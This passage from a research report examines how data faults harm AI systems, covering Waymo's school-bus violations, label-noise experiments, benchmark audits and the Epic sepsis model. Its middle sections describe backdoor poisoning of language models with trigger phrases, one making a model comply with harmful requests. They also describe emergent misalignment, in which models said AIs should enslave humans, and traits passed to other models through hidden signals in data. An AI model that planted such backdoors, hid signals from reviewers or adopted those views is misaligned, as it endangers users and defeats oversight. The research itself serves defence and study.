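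### Checks that shared a source with the fault

In all three cases there was a check in roughly the right place, but it relied on the same source as the fault. The load controller accepted a number because airport staff had confirmed it, but they had done so by closing the flight in the system that had omitted the passengers. The signallers' screen depended on the part of GEST that had failed. CrowdStrike's validation program and the people who wrote the patterns both relied on the definition with 21 fields. Counting the people in the cabin would have exposed the first error, and counting the values the code actually supplied would have exposed the last.

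Machine-learning components can have the same problem when the test data comes from the same source as the training data. SMIRK's human figures, for example, all came from one catalogue that had no girls, so the tests would not have revealed that a detector missed girls.

### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi drove past a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October. The case summary in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists one incident, known from a media report.

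Waymo recalled the software in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. It also mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had found a contributing "software issue" and updated its cars on 17 November.

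Waymo's explanation therefore points to software and design, but a software update for such a system may contain new code, a retrained network or both. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* also reports Waymo's statement that it had met the Austin school district about collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo could have wanted this data because its training data lacked such patterns, but it could equally have needed recordings to test a change in the driving rules, so the statement does not establish that data was a cause.

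The violations continued after the update. By mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, examined one of them. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

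The assistant's answer counts as inaccurate operational data, but it provides no information about the training data. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the car needed to query the assistant and what the assistant could see.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect and what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. More than a year after the incident in Atlanta, neither agency had publicly traced the behaviour to training data or ruled that out.

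### Why case reports give no rate

The cases show that incomplete, outdated or mismatched data can put people at risk or stop millions of computers. There are plenty of others. An appendix to the guidance of the SCSC (2025) describes 38 events in which data was "potentially a causal factor", from the Battle of Agincourt to Covid-19 test results that Excel silently deleted. The SCSC also mentions aircraft that crashed after trying to take off from the wrong runway, and patients who received too much radiation. But these are selected examples, and adding another hundred would not show how often data faults cause harm. That requires a fraction:

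$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{data fault}) = \frac{\text{uses with a data fault that end in an incident}}{\text{all uses with a data fault}}$$

Accident reports help count the incidents that involved wrong data, but they provide almost no information about how often wrong data is used. Suppose an airline has five incidents in which the loadsheet was wrong. If 50 of its flights left with a wrong loadsheet, the chance of an incident on such a flight is one in ten; if 5,000 did, it is one in a thousand. The five reports would look the same in both cases, because nobody investigates the flights that went well.

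The Cambrian line case allows a rough estimate of how often a restart lost the speed limits. The system entered full service in March 2011. If it restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year throughout, there had been about 65 to 80 restarts by October 2017, with one known failure. Earlier failures may have gone unnoticed, because the signallers' screen would have looked normal and three of the four drivers in the known failure reported nothing.

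The number of recorded incidents also depends on who is watching. Some of Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The Straits Times reports 19 violations by Waymo's cars in Austin and six in Atlanta, but nobody can tell which city has the higher rate without knowing how many buses have cameras and how far the cars drive in each. People also have to agree on what counts as a data fault, and analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to include the CrowdStrike outage.

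### Whether investigators look at training data

NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin incident relies on video and on the exchange with the remote assistant, and does not mention training data. Waymo is a party to the investigation, so NTSB may see more than it has published. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Recall reports can be much less informative. Waymo had an earlier recall for cars that hit gates and chains across the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the "Description of the Cause" is "NR", which also appears in other fields without details. The report identifies the affected software only as any version before the release of 7 November 2024. A regulator can use this to check that every car has the new version, but an outsider can't tell whether the old one had a programming error,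 a poor design or too few pictures of chains in its training data.

To trace an incident to training data, investigators would need something like RAIB's replica of the signalling system. This would require the exact images and labels used to train the version of the model that was driving the car, along with the training settings and random seeds that Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to record. A company may be unwilling to hand these over, partly for commercial reasons. Even if investigators found a gap in the data, it might have nothing to do with the incident, so they would have to fill it, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and check whether the car now waits for the bus.

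## Experiments that change the data and leave the code alone

The height classifier has only six training examples, so anyone can recalculate its boundary with one of them missing or mislabelled. A neural network is too complicated for that. To find out what a data fault does to a network, researchers train it on the original data, then deliberately introduce a known fault into the data and train it again. They keep the training program and the test the same. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the data caused the difference.

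Because training depends partly on chance, researchers repeat each run with several random seeds. Let $s(D, r)$ be the test score of a network trained on dataset $D$ with seed $r$, and let $D_q$ be the same dataset after somebody has altered a share $q$ of it. The estimated effect over $R$ runs is

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big[s(D_q, r) - s(D, r)\big]$$

Researchers can find out how much of a fault a network tolerates by trying several values of the share $q$. Many experiments compare results at different values of $q$, or compare two kinds of fault at the same value.

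### Wrong labels

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, added label errors to several medical datasets. One, PathMNIST, consists of small images cut from colorectal cancer slides, each labelled as one of nine tissue types. They altered 20%, 50% or 90% of the labels on about 90,000 training images and tested the resulting networks on 7,180 other images.

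They chose the new labels in two ways. In the first, the new label was random. In the second, a network trained on correct labels estimated which wrong types each image most resembled, and the new label usually came from those. Ma and colleagues consider these look-alike errors more realistic, because human annotators also tend to confuse things that look similar. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over three seeds, of a network with no special protection against wrong labels.

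| Labels altered | Random errors: best point in training | Random errors: end of training | Look-alike errors: best point in training | Look-alike errors: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 52.3% | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| 90% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 20.8% | 15.1% |

With half the labels randomly wrong, the network still reached 93.8% accuracy. If the errors are spread evenly over the eight wrong types, half the images of any tissue keep the correct label and each wrong label appears on only about 6% of them, so a network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will learn the right one. When 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label appears on 10% of the images and each wrong label on about 11%, so the correct label is no longer the most common and accuracy collapses.

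Look-alike errors are more harmful at the middle dose because they repeat the same wrong label. If half the images of one tissue are labeled as a single similar-looking tissue, the wrong label is as common as the right one.

The table also shows that the damage depends on when training stops. Networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later. A developer who trains to the end on the data with 50% random errors gets a network that is wrong almost half the time. In this experiment, choosing a good stopping point did not require a correctly labelled validation set. Accuracy was still 93.0% when Ma and colleagues used one that contained the same kind of errors.

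They also tried ten methods designed for training on wrong labels. With 50% look-alike errors, one called DivideMix raised the best accuracy from 76.6% to 92.3%. It separates out the examples that the network has difficulty fitting and uses their images without their labels. With 90% look-alike errors, none of the ten methods reached 30% accuracy.

*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports the same contrast for a classifier that includes a quantum circuit. With half the PathMNIST labels randomly wrong, the classifier was still 89.8% accurate, against 58.0% for the best rival method. The paper does not claim that it beats its rivals on look-alike errors, and explains that these are harder to ignore because they partly follow the same patterns as the true classes. The best rival's 58.0% is far below the 93.8% that Ma and colleagues obtained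 from ordinary training at its best point, and much closer to their result at the end of training. The two papers may be reporting different points in training, which makes their figures for tolerance hard to compare.

A requirement such as "at least 98% of labels must be correct" is of little use unless it also covers how the errors are distributed.

### Missing rare cases

To find out what happens when training data contains no children, a manufacturer could train one detector on data that includes children and another on the same data with each child replaced by an adult, then count how many children each detector misses. Replacing the images instead of deleting them keeps the dataset the same size. SMIRK has done half of this experiment, since its training data has no children and its final verification set has one. The other half would be to train a second detector on data that includes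 a different child from the one in the verification set.

This is harder than an experiment with wrong labels, because it requires plenty of examples of the rare case, some for training and others for testing. If the case is rare in real-world data, researchers may not have enough for either.

Testing existing detectors on unusual objects is easier. *CODA* (2022) presents a dataset of 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four such objects in each, for example a dog crossing the street. It also tests standard detectors trained on large driving datasets. Their mean average recall, a measure based on the share of objects found, was at most 12.8%.

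CODA did not change the training data, so it does not show whether missing examples caused the detectors' failures. The detectors also work from a fixed list of categories, such as pedestrians and cars, so adding pictures of dogs might not help much unless the designers also added a category for them. A detector designed to find objects outside its list also failed to identify the new objects reliably.

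*M4World* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect, because its developers did change the training data. They added generated video clips of trucks carrying trees, and the detector then found substantially more of these trucks, while its score on ordinary scenes stayed about the same. Someone looking only at the ordinary score would therefore not have noticed that the trucks were missing from the data.

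### Corrupted text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model such as the one behind a chatbot learns to continue text by training on an enormous number of documents, many from the public web. An attacker who can edit web pages may be able to "poison" this data with documents that teach the model a particular behaviour. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase.

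Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would make large models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need to supply many more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

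They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. With some variation in the amount of clean text and three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

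The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for more improbable text, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

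The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This looks inconsistent with the label experiments, in which networks tolerated errors in half the data. The difference is probably that correct labels contradict random wrong ones, whereas ordinary documents don't contain the trigger and so don't contradict the poisoned ones. Adding more ordinary documents lowers the proportion of poisoned ones without teaching the model anything different about the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that a model has to train on poisoned examples for a certain number of steps to learn the behaviour,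 but they leave this for further study.

The backdoor is also hard to detect with ordinary tests, because without the trigger, the fine-tuned models performed about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on unpoisoned data.

The experiments cover only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so they do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a finished product.

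False information in training data can do harm without a trigger phrase when someone asks about the subject. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, implanted false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models. Even a small amount produced harmful models that could compromise patient safety. False medical answers are more hazardous than gibberish because a patient or doctor may believe them and act on them.

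In both studies, the researchers chose faults that would be effective. Accidental errors are usually less consistent, so these results cannot be used to estimate what 250 documents with ordinary mistakes would do.

### Narrow but flawed data

A model can also learn more from fine-tuning data than the data's makers intended. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), the later version of this work, calls the effect emergent misalignment.

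"Emergent Misalignment" fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers each contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to programming. Some asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

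Betley and colleagues also trained models on other data to find out what caused the change. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Training on the same insecure code also had no similar effect when the requests were changed so that the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for example for teaching. They hypothesize that the intention the answers seem to imply matters, as well as their content.

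This is a problem for data assurance. The two datasets had identical answers and differed in the context around the code, so a reviewer who checked only the code would find the same flaws in both.

The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1. It also depends on the share of the data that is flawed. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* cites another team that mixed secure and insecure code and found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure to produce the effect. A backdoor depends instead on the number of bad examples. The share matters here probably because secure and insecure answers to similar requests have opposing effects on the model. The same team found that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment.

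Researchers have since observed the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets. Most of this data is at least partly synthetic, so it is less clear how often natural mistakes would cause it. In one experiment with incorrect data written by people, the model became broadly misaligned, but its answers also tended to become incoherent. Betley and colleagues used another language model to score the answers, and they acknowledge that their questions may not predict harm in practice.

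Reading the data more carefully may not reveal the danger. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting misaligned model generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence that contained a number with negative associations, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A reviewer would see only harmless numbers, so a record of which model produced them would be more useful here than the numbers.

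### Do injected faults resemble natural ones?

Researchers made all of these faults on purpose. Software engineers have long done the same in mutation testing, where they put small errors into a program to check whether its tests detect them. The method helps predict real failures only if the artificial faults behave like real ones.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, examined this for neural networks. They started with real faults that developers had reported and fixed. For every fault, they trained the faulty version, the fixed version and versions with an artificial fault, several times each. A test input exposes a fault if the fixed version answers correctly and the faulty one doesn't.

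Let $A$ be the set of inputs that expose the artificial fault and $B$ the set that expose the real one. In simplified form, the two measures they used are

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose 40 images expose the artificial fault, 100 expose the real one, and 30 expose both. The coupling is 0.75, so an image that exposes the artificial fault usually exposes the real one too. But the similarity is only 0.27, because the real fault also causes many failures that the artificial one doesn't. The actual study uses probabilities, because an input may expose a fault in one training run and not in the next.

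On both measures, faults introduced before training, in the data or the training program, were more realistic than faults introduced directly into a trained network. This supports changing the data and retraining, although it shows only that this approach is better than the other. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that real faults often combine several problems, while each artificial fault in a tool such as DeepCrime is a single change.

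Retraining is slow. Ahmed and colleagues cite two comparisons in which altering finished networks was about 61 and about 150 times faster than retraining. Real faults to compare with are also scarce. In one study they cite, researchers could reproduce fewer than 4% of the relevant problems reported on the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow. Even reproducible faults may be poor examples. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) criticises one such fault because its training data is artificial and so small that the fault has little practical relevance.

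Experiments on driving data usually inject a few simple kinds of error, but *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists 18 that recur in practice. Natural errors can also be systematic. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that misplaced boxes affect fast-moving objects most.

Because of this difference, people who test their safeguards on injected errors can overestimate how many real errors the safeguards will catch. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) evaluated methods for finding label errors automatically. These methods had performed well on artificial errors but had difficulty with real ones, most of which were boxes that annotators had never drawn.

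Researchers can study the effect of real labelling errors by collecting two sets of labels for the same images. Ma and colleagues used 3,100 retinal photographs from community screening, with one set of labels from community health workers and another that experts agreed on. Researchers can train a network on the health workers' labels and test it against the experts' labels. Existing methods for handling wrong labels performed substantially worse under this real-world noise. But experts must label the images again, and the results only show the effect of the errors from that screening programme.

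### From a lower score to a hazard

Most of the experiments report a score, such as accuracy, that treats every mistake alike. Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 tissue images, of which 100 show a tumour, and each makes 70 mistakes. Both are 93% accurate, but if the first misses 5 tumours and the second misses 60, the second is far more dangerous. A data fault may also lower the score without affecting anyone's treatment, by making a network confuse two kinds of healthy tissue.

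An experiment on a network alone also leaves out the later checks in Burton's sequence, such as a pathologist's second look at the slide.

Many studies also use public datasets so that other researchers can repeat the work. PathMNIST's images are small squares already cut from slides and sorted into nine tissue types, whereas a hospital's system has to deal with whole slides from its own laboratory and scanner. The system's makers could run the same experiments on their own data, which would give much better evidence about their product, but outsiders usually can't.

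SMIRK would allow a more complete experiment, since its code, images and simulator scenarios are public. Experimenters could mislabel some pedestrians, retrain the detector, put it back into the simulated car and count how often the car fails to brake or brakes needlessly. This would measure the two hazards directly, at least in the simulator. The experimenters would still have to decide how many labels to get wrong and which ones, and to choose realistically, they would need to know what errors real datasets contain.

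## Audits of datasets and studies of systems in use

Auditors can find which errors real datasets contain by checking existing data instead of altering it. Other researchers study how a finished system performs where people use it.

### How auditors find wrong labels

Rechecking every label in a large dataset costs too much, so auditors usually use a model to flag labels that may be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audits ten popular datasets of images, text and sound this way. It focuses on test data because people often assume that test labels are correct.

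Their method, called confident learning, has a model estimate how probable each label is for each example. The model must judge only examples outside its own training data, because otherwise it may have memorised a wrong label. For an example $x$ with the given label $\tilde{y}$, the method then calculates a margin:

$$\text{margin}(x) = p(\tilde{y} \mid x) - \max_{j \neq \tilde{y}} p(j \mid x)$$

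Suppose somebody has labelled a photograph of a tiger "cheetah", and the model gives "cheetah" a probability of 5% and "tiger" 90%. The margin is −0.85, which is very low. The method also estimates how many labels in the dataset are wrong, based on the pattern of disagreements between labels and predictions. It then flags that number of examples, starting with those that have the lowest margins.

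People then check the flagged examples. Northcutt and colleagues showed each example to five workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked whether the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither applied. The given label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

In a set of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, the method flagged 5,440 labels, and the workers rejected 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the set. Only about half of the rejected labels had a clear correction, with a majority choosing the model's label in 1,428 cases. In the rest, a majority saw both labels or neither, or the workers couldn't agree. Some "label errors" are therefore pictures with no single correct label.

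Across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of 50 million doodles. These error rates are minimums because nobody checked the examples the model didn't flag. A model is also likely to miss an error it has learned from its training data. If annotators had labelled most road workers as "object", a model trained on those labels would give them the same label.

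Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors were mainly systematic confusions between categories, not random slips. This suggests that experimenters should pay more attention to look-alike errors, which did more damage than random ones when half the labels in PathMNIST were wrong. Systematic errors also affect the choice of model, because larger networks reproduced them more often. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on the two image datasets where the researchers checked this. But on ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled examples increased by 6%. A company with messier test data could therefore choose the worse model.

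### Faulty tests for programming and mathematics

Many tests of language models use tasks with an automatic check instead of labels. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, which must then pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

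OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In the largest group, 35.5% of those audited, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the description covered only one of them.

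The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because an earlier model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362. Those could contain the opposite fault, a test that accepts wrong solutions, since models would tend to pass such problems and OpenAI's selection method would exclude them.

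OpenAI also found that some test problems had leaked into training data. Every model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. Overly strict tests lower a model's score and leaked solutions raise it, so the score alone doesn't show how good the model is.

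OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, counted 200 as broken. Software engineers reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers assigned to each, and counted 249 as broken.

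Mathematics problems written and vetted by experts can have a high error rate too. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with human review to follow. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total.

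| Test data | What people checked | Faulty items | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 labels flagged by a model | 2,916 | at least 5.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | about 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | Problems from an AI-assisted review | 147 | 42% |

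The table shows that faults can remain after expert review, and that the number found depends on how people look for them. Readers can't use it to rank the four datasets, because the auditors looked for different faults and chose what to check in different ways.

Faulty test items matter more as a system gets better. Suppose faults make 5% of the problems in a test impossible to pass. They account for a tenth of the failures of a model that fails half the problems, but five-sixths of the failures of a model that fails 6%. The same applies to a pedestrian detector that very rarely misses, because wrong labels limit how low a miss rate the test can confirm. OpenAI uses capability tests in its decisions about safety and deployment, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

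### Eighteen metrics and two trials

Expert audits are slow, so it would be useful to calculate quality scores from the dataset itself. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), by the European standards organisation ETSI, defines 18 such scores, including completeness, accuracy, timeliness, coverage and label quality, and gives formulas for them. ETSI tried them on two public datasets.

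One dataset comes from a NASA simulation of 100 jet engines that run until they fail. It has 20,631 rows and no missing values, so it scored 100% for completeness. It also scored 100% for accuracy, but ETSI checked only one temperature sensor on one engine. A reading counted as correct if it lay within three standard deviations of that sensor's average, and all 192 readings did. A sensor that always read two degrees too high would also have passed.

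ETSI gives the valid range for this sensor as 640 to 645 °C in one place and 640 to 645 °R (degrees Rankine) in another, though 640 °R is only about 82 °C. The score is 100% with either unit, because the check compares the readings only with one another. The dataset scored 75% for traceability because its documentation is unclear about the units of some sensors. To assess timeliness, ETSI had to invent a network with random delays, since a finished file has no arrival times.

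The other dataset contains 32,561 training records from the 1994 US census, each labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000. About 5.6% of the occupations were missing, but they were marked with a question mark, so a check for empty cells would not find them. Twenty-four pairs of records were identical. The combination of age, race, sex and country could be enough to identify a person.

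Some of the other scores are hard to interpret:

- **Label quality, 100%.** ETSI checked that people with capital gains above $50,000 also had the label for a high income. All 153 of them did, but they make up only 0.5% of the records, and their labels are the easiest to get right.
- **Coverage, 100%.** All five racial categories from the census appear in the data. By this measure, driving data with one child and a million adults would cover both groups completely.
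- **Representation bias, a ratio of 0.36.** About 10.9% of the women and 30.6% of the men had high incomes. ETSI divides one figure by the other and treats anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of bias. The ratio would be just as low if every record were correct and women simply earned less. It also doesn't reflect the fact that women account for only a third of the records.

ETSI acknowledges that measuring the accuracy of such data requires an outside source to check it against, for example tax records, and that public datasets rarely come with one. Its formulas are better suited to finding empty cells, duplicates and data that arrives late.

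The metrics could still make closed datasets slightly more transparent, because owners can calculate the scores and publish them without releasing the data. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the working group also built an open-source tool for this. But a published "label quality: 100%" means little unless the owner also says that it came from 153 records.

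### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Audits examine a dataset on its own, but many faults matter only once a system uses the data. Hospitals are a good place to study these faults because they keep detailed records of what happened to each patient after a prediction.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

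The first version drew criticism after an external validation in 2021, a test by people who had no part in building it. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* later combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, based on studies at three sites. Results also differed between hospitals by far more than chance would explain.

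Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression model with fixed coefficients, while the second is a collection of decision trees trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC was much better, between 0.82 and 0.92, but performance still varied a lot between institutions. The model also produced many alerts, and its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) was low, so most alerts were presumably for patients without sepsis.

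A sepsis model can have a good AUROC even if most of its alerts are false, because most patients don't have sepsis. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 40 patients with sepsis and 95 without, so only about 30% of its alerts are correct. Staff who get more than two false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all the alerts.

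The improvement in the second version could be evidence that local training data matters. However, Epic also changed the type of model, and the studies of the two versions involved different patients. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the new type of model once on local data and once on data from elsewhere, then test both on the same patients.

### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

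Hospital records contain the actions of doctors and nurses as well as the patient's condition, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 14:00, orders a blood culture and gives antibiotics. The record now includes both, and at 14:30 the model raises an alert. At 18:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert with the criteria credits the model with a warning time of

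$$18{:}00 - 14{:}30 = 3.5 \text{ hours}$$

The model was half an hour later than the doctor. It may have learned that patients who receive antibiotics often turn out to have sepsis, which is true but doesn't help a doctor who has just prescribed antibiotics.

The second version of Epic's model is vulnerable to this problem because its inputs include medication and procedures. The outcome it predicts may also depend on the doctor's decisions. Version 2 was trained to predict sepsis under the international Sepsis-3 definition, and researchers who apply this definition to electronic records usually infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. The same order can then influence both the model's prediction and the outcome treated as correct.

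Researchers can guard against this by discarding every prediction made after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. Many evaluations simply take the highest score from each patient's stay, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out. Unless they also set an early cut-off, a late score counts as much as an early one. External validations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences in how researchers handled timing may explain part of that range.

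A useful alert can also make a model look worse than it is. If staff respond to an alert with early treatment and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm.

### Evidence about monitoring

Companies that run machine-learning systems often use other software to monitor them, for example to detect missing values, distribution shift or a drop in accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on such monitoring, 37 of them academic publications and 57 "grey literature", such as preprints and the websites of monitoring tools. It sorted the sources by the evidence each gave that its approach works.

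| Evidence | Academic | Grey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only, with no reported evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Test on a public dataset | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Test on a proprietary dataset | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| User study | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not applicable (reports on practice, with no approach to evaluate) | 13 | 3 | 16 |

Claims without a reported evaluation were the most common form of evidence, accounting for 45 of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production. These claims are often about how widely customers use a product. One company says that more than 4,000 teams use its tool, and another says that it has monitored over 10 billion predictions. Neither figure measures how many faults the tool caught or missed.

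The companies may have tested their products without publishing the results, so the 45 sources aren't evidence that the tools don't work. Naveed and colleagues also excluded methods that had only been tested on benchmarks and showed no sign of practical use. The counts therefore cover monitoring that people deploy or sell, and would be different for academic research as a whole.

The review also covers the problems people have when monitoring a system. The most frequently reported, in 31 sources, was working out which part of the system had caused a fault. Another 15 sources mentioned a lack of correct answers to compare predictions with, because these answers arrive late, never arrive, or change when somebody acts on the prediction. None of the 94 sources covered a complete system, from the incoming data to the effects on users, so a monitor may detect a symptom in one part of a system when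 the cause is in another.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Unlike experiments with injected faults, observation shows which faults occur naturally and includes the people and procedures around a system. A laboratory test of the sepsis model alone wouldn't show that nurses had stopped reading the alerts.

Very different causes can produce the same failure in a system in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car that misreads a rare road sign. The training data may have contained too few pictures of the sign, or the developers may have chosen training settings that gave the best overall score but left the model unable to recognise it. An observer sees a misread sign in both cases, but only the first cause calls for more pictures.

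A measured shift in the incoming data may come from a fault in the code rather than in the data. The same review mentions a software module that calculates the temperature in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit, which would cause a monitor to report unusually low temperatures.

Auditors can identify a data fault directly, but they rarely trace it to harm. Northcutt and colleagues showed that thousands of ImageNet labels are wrong, but nobody can tell from this whether any of those errors contributed to an accident.

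Audits also depend on access to the data. The ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues checked were open to anyone. Most of FrontierMath is private, but Epoch AI, which developed it with OpenAI funding, has the problems and could arrange its own review. A hospital can count the cases a purchased model missed even if it has no access to the data the supplier used to develop the model.

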